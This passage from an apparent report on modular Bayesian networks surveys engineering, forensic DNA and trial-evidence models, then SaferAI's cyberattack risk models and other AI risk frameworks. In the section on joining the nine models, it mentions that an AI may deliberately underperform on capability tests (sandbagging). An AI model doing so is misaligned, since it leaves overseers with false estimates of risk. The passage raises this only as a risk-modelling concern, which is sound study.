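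Their best-known numbers come from the insurance network, where each class occurs only once and there is nothing to pool. The improvement there came from the questions about interfaces, which ruled out many arcs before the algorithm began. Langseth and Nielsen used the learned networks to predict the cost of insurance and measured the relative error:

| Data | Without interface information | With interface information |
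|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cases | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 8,000 cases | 0.29 | 0.22 |

With the interface information, 2,000 cases gave a smaller error than 8,000 cases without it. The advantage of having this information was much smaller with 8,000 cases. Langseth and Nielsen warn against drawing general conclusions about prediction from this test, but one would expect knowledge about the structure to help most when data are scarce, as they are for most AI risks.

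Pooling gives a misleading estimate when one instance is very different from the others. Suppose nine of the ten monitoring teams detect 10 of their 20 attacks and the tenth detects only 2. The pooled estimate is 92 / 200 = 0.46, which is slightly too low for the nine teams and far too high for the tenth, whose rate is 0.10. Collecting ten times as many cases from every team wouldn't help, because the pooled estimate would still be about 0.46. The modeller should compare each instance with the pool before accepting the result. If the tenth team had a detection rate of 0.46, its chance of detecting 2 or fewer of 20 attacks would be less than one in a thousand.

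Langseth and Nielsen also tested their algorithm on an instance whose class was unknown, by withholding whether one of the cows was a milk cow or a meat cow. The algorithm learned a model under each class and kept the more probable combination of class and model. The result was comparable to a model learned with the correct class, although they had deliberately made the two types of cow similar. With more distinct types, as few as ten observations were enough to identify the class. A risk team could use the same method to decide whether its weakest monitoring team needs its own class.

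Cases may also depend on one another. If the 200 attacks came from 20 criminal campaigns that each targeted all ten teams, and every campaign fooled either all the teams or none, the data would contain only 20 independent results, and the standard error would again be 0.11. The analyst should therefore record which campaign each attack belonged to.

These checks matter more when software updates the tables without human review. In *Parameter Learning Algorithms for Continuous Model Improvement Using Operational Data*, Madsen, Jeppesen and colleagues use object-oriented networks to diagnose manufacturing failures and study how to improve the networks continuously from operational data. A factory can produce such data all the time, but a few unusual cases may make up most of the record of AI incidents, so someone should review each case before it changes a class that many pathways use.

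### Errors that spread by inheritance

An error in a reused class spreads to every instance, just as a correction does. Suppose somebody types 0.05 instead of 0.50 for the detection rate of a fully staffed team facing a capable model. The probability that an attack fails drops from 0.45 to 0.135 in all ten instances of *Safeguard*, and in every subclass that inherits the table. If the teams had separate copies, only one result would be wrong, and it would look suspicious beside the other nine. Because the instances share a class, they all agree, and comparing them with one another will not expose the error. The owner of the class therefore needs to test it against outside records.

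A correction may also fail to reach a subclass that has its own version of the table. If the subclass for teams with an alert-ranking tool has its own table because *Detected* has an extra parent there, correcting *Safeguard* doesn't change that table. It may still contain the mistaken 0.05, copied when someone wrote the subclass. After each correction, the owner should list which subclasses inherit the table and which don't, and ask the owners of those that don't where their numbers came from.

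### Keeping a record of versions

Mahoney and Laskey ask for software that keeps the history of a model, documents each change and the reason for it, logs who may change what and how, and makes it easy to compare two versions. Some of this existed at the time. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 1994) describes Netview, a program with version control for editing a network derived from a large medical knowledge base.

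A result from a modular model depends on the combination of submodel versions used. Team A may be on its third version while team B is on its second. Anyone publishing a probability should therefore list the version of every submodel behind it, along with the evidence entered. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a difference between two reports comes from new evidence or a changed probability table.

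The history also has to record why numbers are equal. Mahoney and Laskey point out that entering the same distribution several times doesn't show whether the equality is deliberate or accidental. In the access-controls model, both harms have a probability of 0.05 when controls are adequate. The teams may have used one estimate of how often adequate controls fail, or reached the same figure by chance. If a new study raises the figure for harm A to 0.08, team B has to revise its number only if the teams used a shared estimate.

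Mahoney and Laskey planned to reuse the scenarios from their original tests as regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change to see what else has changed. After team A changes 0.30 to 0.50, the stored result for B after observing A will no longer match, and its owner can replace 0.26 with 0.30 and record the reason. The stored results for B without evidence, and for B with weak controls entered, should still be 0.12 and 0.40. If either has changed, the revision had an effect that team A didn't intend. Software can run all the scenarios overnight, but it shouldn't overwrite the expected results automatically, because any mistake would then become the standard for later tests.

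## How have large modular models fared outside AI?

Engineers, forensic scientists and food-policy researchers have all built Bayesian networks from submodels. Their projects offer some evidence about whether this approach saves work and whether the models stay in use after their developers stop working on them.

### A network for judging software before delivery

The consultancy Agena built a network for a customer that needed to know how dangerous new software-based systems were likely to be. The customer wanted a first prediction while suppliers were still bidding, revisions as documents and test results arrived, and an assessment of the organisations that would test each system. Neil and colleagues published a smaller version, with some names and connections changed for confidentiality. It has a core submodel of nine variables and four outer submodels of three to seven variables each.

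| Submodel | What it estimates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (the core) | Frequency of failures multiplied by their severity | Difficulty of the problem, quality of the supplier, test results |
| Severity | Harm per failure | Financial loss, harm to people |
| Supplier | Quality of the supplier | Its strategy and resources |
| Test quality | How good the testing is | Coverage, diversity and resources of the tests |
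| Competence | Ability of the testing organisation | Its past record, and how similar that work was |

Each submodel occurs only once, so the network doesn't reuse any probability tables. Its developers reused idioms instead. For example, three of the outer submodels use the reconciliation idiom to make their estimates agree with the core's. The main benefit the developers claim is that the finished network is easy to explain to subject experts.

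The software keeps apart variables that have the same name in different submodels, but a person comparing two printed diagrams may confuse them. "Competence", for example, means the supplier's competence in one submodel and the testing organisation's in another, and "resources" also has two meanings.

The core submodel's published formulas also assume, questionably, that the severity of a failure doesn't depend on the supplier. Suppose half of all suppliers are poor, with four failures a year that cost $3 million each, and the other half are good, with one failure a year that costs $1 million. The average yearly loss is $6.5 million. A model that multiplies the average frequency, 2.5, by the average severity, $2 million, gives only $5 million. (These figures are invented, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.) The customer's full version may have included this dependence,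 but it is confidential, so outsiders can't check.

Neil and colleagues don't compare the network's predictions with later failures or give a history of its revisions. They do say the method went through an extensive validation exercise in the SERENE project, in which six organisations built networks for different approaches to safety assessment.

In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) continued work on the existing graph of a related model and produced its first complete, working version. This required a large probability table for a single variable, the performance of the design process. They report that tables of this size raise difficult questions in general. Dividing a network into submodels wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the model can't run until somebody fills in its largest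 table.

### TRACS and the bids for military vehicles

The largest network that Neil and colleagues mention is TRACS, the Transport Reliability Assessment and Calculation System. The UK Ministry of Defence used it to help assess bids to build military vehicles. For a typical vehicle, they write, the network has 350 nodes and over 100 million state combinations. The second figure may be the size of the probability tables. It can't be the number of ways to assign a state to all 350 nodes, since 27 yes/no nodes alone have 134 million.

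Traditional predictions of vehicle reliability relied on failures recorded during trials or use. In *Using Bayesian belief networks to predict the reliability of military vehicles*, Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2001) also use evidence about a vehicle's design and the company's processes, which is available earlier. In one small part of their system, TRACS, the quality of the design process influences the quality of the inspection documents. An assessor who receives poor documents can therefore lower the estimate of the design process's quality before any vehicle is built.

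The Centre for Software Reliability's *Reliability Data for Military Vehicle Systems* (2004) lists five staff and £160,000 in development funding for September 1996 to February 1999. The centre's page *Improving System Reliability Prediction using Bayesian Nets* describes the first phase, which had £25,000 for a detailed specification and sample networks. The centre calls the result a usable tool that would greatly improve predictions made before testing, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

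*Evaluation of Bayes Linear Modelling to Support Reliability Assessment During Procurement* (Revie, 2008), a doctoral thesis that includes two projects with the ministry, gives an outside view of TRACS. Revie reports that its users considered it extremely useful, but nobody in the ministry had modified it for other environments or projects nine years after the funding ended.

Revie's explanation is that every purchase is different, so the ministry's reliability specialists would need a new network for each one, and they had neither the time nor the statistical training to build it. In Revie's view, a full Bayesian network is worth the effort only if people can use it many times or the problem is of the utmost importance. The costs of TRACS illustrate the first condition, since £160,000 comes to £32,000 per bid over 5 bids but only £1,600 per bid over 100.

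The thesis favours a rival method, so its criticisms need to be read with some care. Revie gives the example of a failure rate with three possible states, which depends on which of three manufacturers builds the system and how well that manufacturer understands the requirements (also three states). Revie says an expert would have to supply 27 probabilities, but 18 are enough because the three probabilities for each combination of parent states add up to 1.

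Revie's alternative is the Bayes linear method, which uses means, variances and covariances instead of full probability distributions. Ten variables need only 65 numbers, far fewer than most probability tables, but the method does not give the chance of an extreme outcome. Revie also does not settle whether the limitation lay in Bayesian networks or in the ministry.

TRACS therefore seems to have served its original purpose well without supplying parts for other models. A team that hopes to reuse submodels elsewhere needs people who can adapt them, and the original users may not have those skills.

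### Family members in DNA cases

Forensic DNA suits classes far better. A DNA profile records which variants, called alleles, a person has at certain stretches of DNA, called markers. A person has two alleles at each marker, one from each parent. An inheritance class takes a parent's two alleles as inputs and passes on one of them, each with probability 1/2. A family with three children needs six instances of this class per marker, because each child inherits two alleles. The same class works for any other family.

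In a simple paternity case, a mother has two copies of allele A at one marker and her child has A and B. The child must have inherited B from the father. The alleged father has B and C, so he would pass on B with probability 0.5. If 10% of the alleles in the population are B, an unrelated man would pass it on with probability 0.1. The evidence is therefore 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times as likely if the alleged father is the real father as it is if an unrelated man is. Ten independent markers with the same ratio give a combined ratio of 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

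Dawid, Mortera and Vicard (2006), in *Representing and solving complex DNA identification cases using Bayesian networks*, used object-oriented networks to handle complications that arise in real cases, including missing family members, mutations and silent alleles (alleles that the laboratory test fails to detect). They found that allowing for silent alleles can substantially change the evidence for paternity.

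An eleventh marker shows how this can happen. The mother has B and C, the child shows only B, and the alleged father shows only A. Without silent alleles, the man can't be the father, because he has no B to pass on. But he may have A and a silent allele, and the child may have inherited the silent one. If A and B each make up 10% of alleles and silent ones make up 0.1%, the probability that he has a silent allele is:

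2 × 0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.001) = 0.0196

He would pass on a silent allele only half the time if he had one, so the probability that he has one and passes it on is 0.0098. The probability that an unrelated man would pass on either B or a silent allele is 0.101. The likelihood ratio for this marker is therefore about 0.097 instead of 0. Across all eleven markers, the evidence is still about 950,000 times as likely if he is the father than if an unrelated man is. A modeller who uses classes can add the silent allele once, in the shared definitions, and the change applies to every family member.

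Reuse can also spread a false independence assumption. A class for people whose parents are outside the family tree might draw their alleles independently from the population. If the mother, the alleged father and the real father come from the same small community, their alleles are related through shared ancestors. Hepler and Weir (2008), in *Object-oriented Bayesian networks for paternity cases with allelic dependencies*, extended the networks to include this dependence. A standard formula in forensic genetics gives the probability that the next allele is B:

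P(next allele is B) = (m × t + (1 − t) × p) / (1 + (n − 1) × t)

Here p is the frequency of B in the population, t measures shared ancestry, n is the number of alleles already seen, and m is how many of those were B. In the first paternity example, n is 4, m is 1 and p is 0.1. If t is 0.03, an unrelated man would pass on B with probability 0.117 instead of 0.1. Allowing for shared ancestry as a common cause lowers the ratio for one marker only slightly, from 5 to 4.3, but it lowers the ratio for all ten markers from 9.8 million to 2.1 million.

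Forensic networks also have the clearest record of later revision. Dawid and Mortera's chapter, *Graphical Models for Forensic Analysis*, includes a genotype submodel that allows for differences between subpopulations, adapted from work published in 2009. Cereda's 2017 thesis, *Current challenges in statistical DNA evidence evaluation*, includes object-oriented networks, first published in 2014, for a newer kind of test on mixtures with very unequal amounts of DNA from different people. This is good evidence that researchers could extend the approach to new problems for years. It is weaker evidence of how well one organisation could maintain a working model, which requires somebody to correct old versions and answer users' questions.

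### What a closed submodel can hide

Putting details inside submodels makes a large diagram easier to read, but it also hides some dependencies. Dawid and colleagues faced this trade-off when they modelled evidence from the first trial over the murder of Meredith Kercher. (Italy's supreme court finally cleared both defendants in 2015.) They considered only whether a particular kitchen knife could have caused the wounds and left out the DNA evidence, but still began with about fifty facts, claims and pieces of testimony.

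Their top-level graph shows the main propositions, and most of the testimony is inside submodels. One class describes the knife that caused a wound and occurs twice, once for each of the victim's two wounds. Another submodel contains three experts' testimony on whether there was a single knife. It assumes that their testimony is independent once the relevant facts about the knives are known. Dawid and colleagues warn that this assumption might be unreasonable if the witnesses had conferred.

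Ignoring this warning can change the calculated probabilities. As an illustration, Dawid and colleagues suggest that an expert would call the wounds compatible with a single knife with probability 0.9 if there was one knife, and 0.2 if there was more than one. If a second expert with the same probabilities independently gives the same testimony, the two opinions together raise the probability of a single knife from 0.50 to 0.95. If the second expert merely repeated the first one's opinion, the probability should rise only to 0.82. The top-level graph doesn't show which case applies, because it hides the contents of the module.

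There are two replies to this criticism. Readers can open the box in the software, and Dawid and colleagues have published their files. They also describe a mechanical procedure for checking d-separation in any network. To check whether two variables are independent given a third:

1. Delete everything except the three variables and their ancestors.
2. Draw a line between any two parents of the same child.
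3. Turn all arrows into plain lines.
4. Look for a path between the first two variables that avoids the third.

If there is no such path, the graph implies that the two variables are independent given the third. Software could run this check on the joined network and list the results for reviewers.

These replies are only partly convincing. The procedure can reveal that the model treats two experts as independent, but somebody must still ask whether they talked to each other. Dawid and colleagues themselves question whether users fully understand the dependencies in Bayesian networks, including networks that aren't divided into submodels, but they didn't test this on readers. A useful test would be to show some reviewers a model as submodels and others the same model as one graph, then count how many missing dependencies each group finds.

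We can't use the murder network to judge whether modular models give accurate answers, because its builders left most of the probabilities unspecified. They also expect that other people would have drawn quite different networks from the same evidence.

### How much work did reuse save?

Most of the evidence for saved effort comes from developers' own statements. Neil and colleagues say that idioms sped up their work, and Hepler and Weir say that objects greatly simplify building and interpreting forensic models. Neil and Fenton list applications from mid-air collisions to losses at financial institutions, and say that their methods helped to build many models "now in everyday use". These developers have relevant experience, but they also have a stake in the methods, and they give no count of hours to support these statements.

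Some studies have compared modular networks with undivided ones on computing time, such as the SPOOK experiments, or on the accuracy of learned networks, such as Langseth and Nielsen's test on car insurance. Neither of these two studies measured how long people took to build or revise a model.

Other shortcuts make the developers' statements harder to interpret. Neil and Fenton also use ranked nodes, whose states run in order from, say, "very low" to "very high". The software treats these states as positions on a numerical scale and fills in the probability table from a bell curve, cut off at both ends. The centre of the curve can be a weighted average of the parents:

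mean = (w1 × x1 + ... + wk × xk) / (w1 + ... + wk)

Here x1 to xk are the parents' values and w1 to wk are their weights. In the software safety network, the supplier's resources depend on four factors. If all five variables have five states, a full table has 5^5, or 3,125, entries. With a ranked node, the experts need to agree on only four weights and a variance. This reduction would be just as large in an undivided network, so a project that uses both ranked nodes and submodels can't show how much the submodels contributed.

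Ranked nodes also have drawbacks. A supplier that scores 0.9 on three factors and 0.1 on financial health averages 0.7 with equal weights, although it may be about to go bankrupt. Neil and Fenton allow the minimum of the parents as an alternative, which would give 0.1. They warn that the method can miss interactions between parents, and that a table that matches the experts' beliefs may need recalibration once it is in a larger network. The time spent on recalibration should be subtracted from any time saved by building the submodels separately.

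Records of later revision are the sparsest of the three kinds of evidence. The nuclear model had at least one documented revision and the forensic networks had several extensions, while TRACS remained in its original setting. None of these records compares the effort of revising a modular model with that of changing an undivided one.

### What made the successes easier?

DNA networks have an advantage over most other risk models because their most frequently repeated component follows a known law. Apart from rare mutations, the probability that a parent passes on a given allele is 1/2 in every family, so no expert has to estimate it. Some probability tables can also be worked out by logic. In the murder network, three yes/no facts determine whether the kitchen knife caused the smaller wound, so all eight rows of that table contain only probabilities of 0 and 1.

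The interfaces are also narrow, because at each marker a parent influences a child's profile through a single allele. The remaining numbers, such as allele frequencies, can come from large population samples. A laboratory can test the finished network on families whose relationships it already knows.

AI risk pathways have repeated components, such as monitoring teams and capability tests, but their probabilities follow no comparable law. A team's detection rate depends on its staff, its tools and the attackers it faces, and may change with the next AI model. Revie recounts a story from a defence conference about a country that bought aircraft from another and ordered spare parts according to the seller's failure records. The seller had flown from aircraft carriers, which wore out the undercarriages, while the buyer flew over desert, which clogged the air filters. The buyer soon ran out of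 filters and had far too many undercarriages. A detection rate from one company could likewise be wrong for another, however well the class containing it is designed.

Environmental and food policy is a closer comparison for AI risk than DNA is. The food-security work of Barons and colleagues and the British bee model both depend on experts' judgements instead of a known law. If conditions had changed, a team reusing a graph would still have to obtain new judgements.

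Some AI questions meet Revie's conditions for a worthwhile network. A developer may have to ask the same questions before each release, so it could use one network many times, and a possible catastrophe could justify building a model for a single use. The safest parts to reuse are those whose probability tables follow from a definition, such as whether an event counts as a reportable incident under a particular law. Another company could reuse the graph for a monitoring team or an attack step, but it would need its own evidence for the probabilities.

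## How far have AI risk models been built this way?

AI risk modellers have so far mostly built separate models from a common template rather than one large network from connected submodels. The main example is the set of nine cyberattack models that SaferAI published in December 2025. Each is a Bayesian network with no link to the other eight.

### Four factors

All nine models estimate the yearly damage from one kind of attack with the same formula:

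expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues give full baseline numbers for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, assuming AI offers attackers no useful help. Criminals break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The baseline assumes ten groups of about ten people, with each group making 200 attempts a year. Of these attempts, 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year.

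The other scenarios include an amateur who redirects invoice payments and, at the other extreme, a state agency that steals missile designs. Between them are data theft using purchased passwords, the sale of stolen passwords, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service with traffic), ransomware attacks on large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

The four factors in the formula are not fully separate, because the estimated number of attempts depends partly on the success rate. Murray and colleagues chose 200 attempts after comparing three rough estimates. A group's working hours would allow about 150. Dividing the known number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of 10% gives about 350. Combining the same success rate with how often a group needs to collect a ransom to stay motivated gives 400. But they later adopted a success rate of 6.4%,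 which would raise the last two estimates to about 550 and 625. They put more weight on working hours, so 200 may still be reasonable. The graph has no arc between the success rate and the number of attempts, so anyone who revises the first should also revisit the second.

### Combining the steps of an attack

To estimate the probability of success, the modellers divide the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as gaining initial access, and several techniques for achieving each one. The ransomware model uses 11 of them. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the previous step succeeding.

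Where a tactic is divided into techniques, one of three rules combines them. Suppose phishing would get an attacker into a network with probability 0.3 and a software exploit would do so with probability 0.2, independently of each other. (These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.)

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
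| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.44 |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.275 |

The last row assumes that three quarters of attackers choose phishing. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who could smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but would risk exposure by trying both.

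The OR rule is noisy-OR without the background probability for causes outside the model. Forgetting a technique therefore lowers the estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, but left out the background term for simplicity.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities saves experts a lot of work, because they never have to estimate how likely a later step is after an earlier one has failed and ended the attack. However, the network can't be used to reason freely about its own steps. For example, an investigator can't enter the fact that attackers gained administrator rights and read off a new probability for how they got in. The cyber report acknowledges this limit, but it removes much of what distinguishes a Bayesian network from a simple chain of multiplications.

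The steps are also coarse. Each one either succeeds or fails, although a real attacker may steal half the data or leave traces that make recovery cheaper. An attacker may move from computer to computer several times, but experts have to give one probability for all those moves together.

### From a benchmark score to uplift

The models connect AI to the four factors through two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding. Experts estimate the value of each factor if attackers have full access to an AI system that can reliably solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

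Small increases in several factors can produce a large increase in expected damage because the factors are multiplied together. Suppose AI raises the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 12, the attempts per group from 200 to 220, the success rate from 6.4% to 8% and the damage per successful attack from $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The expected damage rises from $102 million to $190 million, an uplift of 86%, although no single factor rises by more than 25%.

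Each factor depends on only one benchmark, and some benchmarks suit their factors better than others. BountyBench includes attacks on public web applications, so it is a sensible guide to initial access. The estimated size of the ransom depends on Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but Murray and colleagues suspect that ransoms have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing relies on.

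Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the modellers need a rule for turning a system's results into a level. The best BountyBench system they knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the rule puts the system at level 14. The estimates for that level assume an AI that can solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, but this system had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones. It also had three tries at each task.

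The human experts worked with only five of the tasks, so the modellers had to pick the hardest of those five that was no higher than level 14. They used a task that they rank 13th in the text but 16th in a table. If the table is right, their rule should have selected the task ranked 3rd. It isn't clear how much this would change the results, but a second team could find this kind of error only because the first published its working.

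### What happens when a benchmark is saturated?

The models' "state of the art" setting dates from October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks Anthropic tested it on, and the best BountyBench result was 12.5%. Cybench scores have risen a great deal since. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the tasks when it had 30 attempts at each. That is an easier standard than solving them reliably, but it means Cybench can measure little further improvement.

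A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems get nearly everything right. The mapping then has no higher level, so all later systems receive the same risk estimate. The model would give the same expected damage for a system that can only solve the puzzles and one that could carry out a whole attack without human help. On Cybench, the estimate stops rising slightly before saturation, because the hardest task in the mapping ranks 38th of 42. The problem is easy to overlook because the software still produces a number.

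Murray and colleagues therefore require unsaturated benchmarks, but any benchmark may become saturated later. Replacing one takes a lot of work because the experts' estimates are tied to its tasks. The ransomware model has ten factors that depend on AI, each with five levels, so every expert must give 50 best guesses per round, with a range and reasons for each.

Using two benchmarks for every factor would be worse, because experts would have to make a best guess for each of 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, or 250 across the ten factors. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a hidden variable for the underlying capability as future work, which would follow the measurement idiom. If the hidden variable had five levels, the ten factors would still need 50 best guesses. Each benchmark would need a table with five rows of four probabilities (the fifth follows from the others), so two benchmarks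 would add 40 numbers, for a total of 90 instead of 250. Modelers could then replace a saturated benchmark by writing one new table, without changing the experts' estimates for the factors.

This only works if the hidden variable captures everything about the AI that matters to the attack. A single scale for "cyber capability" might not, since an AI could be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at deceiving employees.

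### Human and simulated experts

For the small-company ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a study that followed the IDEA protocol. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, perhaps without looking at it, and another gave the same value for every level of AI.

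Recruiting a panel like this for all nine scenarios would have been very slow, so for the other eight, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts had only one round, because a second didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly with the human experts'. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each half as high, the expected damage would be an eighth as high. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated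 experts'.

The comparison shows that a result from one of the other eight models could change by a factor of ten if people took the language model's place. We can't tell which group was closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true uplift. The comparison also covers only one scenario, and the simulated experts might do better or worse on sabotage or espionage.

### What the nine models found

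In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause of uplift across the scenarios.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected damage fell. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another comes from how the models turn an estimate into an average. For quantities, the average is:

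mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million, with a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that the damage with AI is most likely $2.5 million, with a range from $1 million to $5 million. The most likely value has risen, but the mean has fallen to $2.7 million because the range is narrower. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges in this way. Some of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore come from this narrowing rather than from any effect of AI.

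The uncertainty is very large in any case. For ransomware attacks on small companies with AI at the 2025 level, the middle 90% of the simulated estimates of average yearly damage runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. This range doesn't include variation in damage from year to year. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the models for comparisons, such as where defenders should act first. That seems right within a scenario, but comparisons between scenarios need more care because the narrowing of ranges affects some scenarios more than others.

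### Is this modular construction?

The nine models use the same four factors, catalogue of steps, rules for combining techniques, two benchmarks and way of collecting estimates. This shared method is closest to an idiom, like those for law and medicine.

The SaferAI work isn't object-oriented in the strict sense, because its reports describe no classes or instances. Murray and colleagues place what they call "fragments" of fault trees and event trees inside their networks, but these are ordinary pieces of a graph, not the network fragments that Laskey and Mahoney proposed.

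Some parts would make good classes. Two of the scenarios describe the same kind of ransomware attack on companies of different sizes, and another two describe sabotage of small and large electricity companies. Both models in a pair could include the same class for breaking in, with the attacker's skill and the target's defences as inputs.

Before doing this, the modellers would have to make sure that each step means the same thing in every model. In the model of criminals who sell stolen passwords, reconnaissance (researching the targets) always succeeds, because an attack that fails at this stage never begins. The benefit of good research appears in later steps, for instance as a more convincing phishing email. If one of those later steps were moved into a model where reconnaissance can fail, the benefit could be counted twice. The same applies to evading defences, which some models include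 in other steps instead of treating it as a separate one.

The benchmark score is the only variable that clearly belongs to all nine models, but each model has its own copy. This does no harm when the user sets every copy to the same level. But if the user is unsure how capable the attackers' AI is, nine separate copies leave out the dependence between the scenarios, just as two separate *Capable model* nodes did for the safeguards.

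### What would it take to join the nine models?

Combining the nine models into one would first require a shared node for what the AI can really do. All nine assume that the benchmark results are accurate. But testers may not try hard enough to bring out an AI's abilities, or the AI may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Either problem would make every model underestimate the risk at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such underestimation to matter more than any other number once modellers include it.

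A second shared node would represent whether attackers can get past the AI developer's safeguards. The models assume that they can. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of access, but this should apply only to the uplift. In the earlier example, AI raised the damage from $102 million to $190 million. If attackers have a 50% chance of access, the expected damage is:

102 + 0.5 × (190 − 102) = $146 million

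Multiplying the whole $190 million by 0.5 would give $95 million, which is less than the damage without any AI.

The models also draw on overlapping groups of attackers. Murray and colleagues assume there are about 200 ransomware groups of ten people each, and they assign ten of these groups to the small-company scenario. If AI leads five of those ten to attack large companies instead, the large-company model should gain five groups and the small-company model should lose five. When the models are separate, it is easy to add the groups to one without removing them from the other.

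Some scenarios feed into others. Criminals who sell stolen passwords do most of their harm when somebody else uses them, and another scenario begins with an attacker buying passwords. The model of these sellers currently includes a rough estimate of the damage from later ransomware attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining models together in future. If the sellers' model attributed $40 million a year to those later attacks, the modellers would have to remove that sum once a connected ransomware model counted the same attacks. They would also need to use the same unit in each model, since one phishing campaign may reach thousands of companies, while an attack has a single target.

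None of the nine models includes defenders. A joined model would need at least a node for how quickly companies adopt better defences, because the same security product may protect against several of the attacks.

Finally, some links are missing within each model. More criminals will probably try an attack that is more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model this directly. Suppose that attacks are equally likely to be easy, with 16 groups and a success rate of 10%, or hard, with 4 groups and a success rate of 2.8%. The averages are 10 groups and 6.4%, as in the baseline, and multiplying them gives $102 million. The correct expected damage is $137 million:

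(0.5 × 16 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.028) × 200 × $0.8 million = $137 million

Because the model multiplies the factors, a missing dependence between them changes even the expected damage, unlike a missing dependence between scenarios. The SaferAI models avoid part of this error because several factors depend on the same benchmark and each simulation run takes all its values from one expert. If that expert is pessimistic about every factor, all the values in the run are pessimistic.

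### Other AI risk models

In the early 2020s, before the SaferAI models, a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) mapped many AI risks together. It charted the arguments about whether advanced AI would lead to catastrophe, including how such AI might arise, how quickly it might improve and whether its goals would match those of its developers. The researchers built the map in Analytica, which let them divide it into modules. They used it mainly to show which disagreements led people to different conclusions, and it did not supply an agreed set of probabilities.

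A successor, AMTAIR, is meant to automate this work by using language models to extract arguments from published texts and turn them into Bayesian networks. A first draft could then take much less work. But two texts may use a term such as "misaligned" differently, and their networks would then have the same problem as those of the two teams that used "serious incident" differently.

Wisakanto and colleagues took another route in 2025 by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents happen. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. They trace paths from these to harm in both directions and summarise the results in a report card. For the likelihood of a harmful scenario, the framework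 multiplies three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If these are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the result is 0.001. Assessors choose broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities, which suits a subject with so little data. The framework searches for hazards more systematically than SaferAI does when it selects scenarios, but Murray and colleagues find that the search can produce an overwhelming number of them. The framework is a procedure for assessors rather than a network, so it cannot update one pathway when evidence arrives about another.

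Biological risk is harder to connect to a benchmark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the risk of biological misuse and compares the thresholds at which AI companies say they would act. The thresholds depend on phrases such as "significantly help", and the version of Anthropic's policy that the paper examines no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that an AI has crossed one. A network for this risk would need a definition node to connect test results to the wording, and people could reasonably disagree about that node's probability table.

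The network that Jackson and colleagues proposed for AI-enabled cyberattacks comes closest to a joined model, since it would combine evidence about several risk pathways into joint estimates, but it remains a proposal. In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method. Their list of open questions includes how to structure risk models and how to use several of them together.

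MTAIR's modules are the closest match to the submodels described here, but they organise a single map and are not reusable classes. The SaferAI models, MTAIR and the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues therefore do not test object-oriented construction for AI risk.

### Separate models or one joined model?

The strongest reason to keep the scenarios separate is the expert time a joined model would take. Estimating the uplift for one model took up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and such people are rare. A joined model would need the same estimates, plus estimates for the connections between scenarios, about which even less is known.

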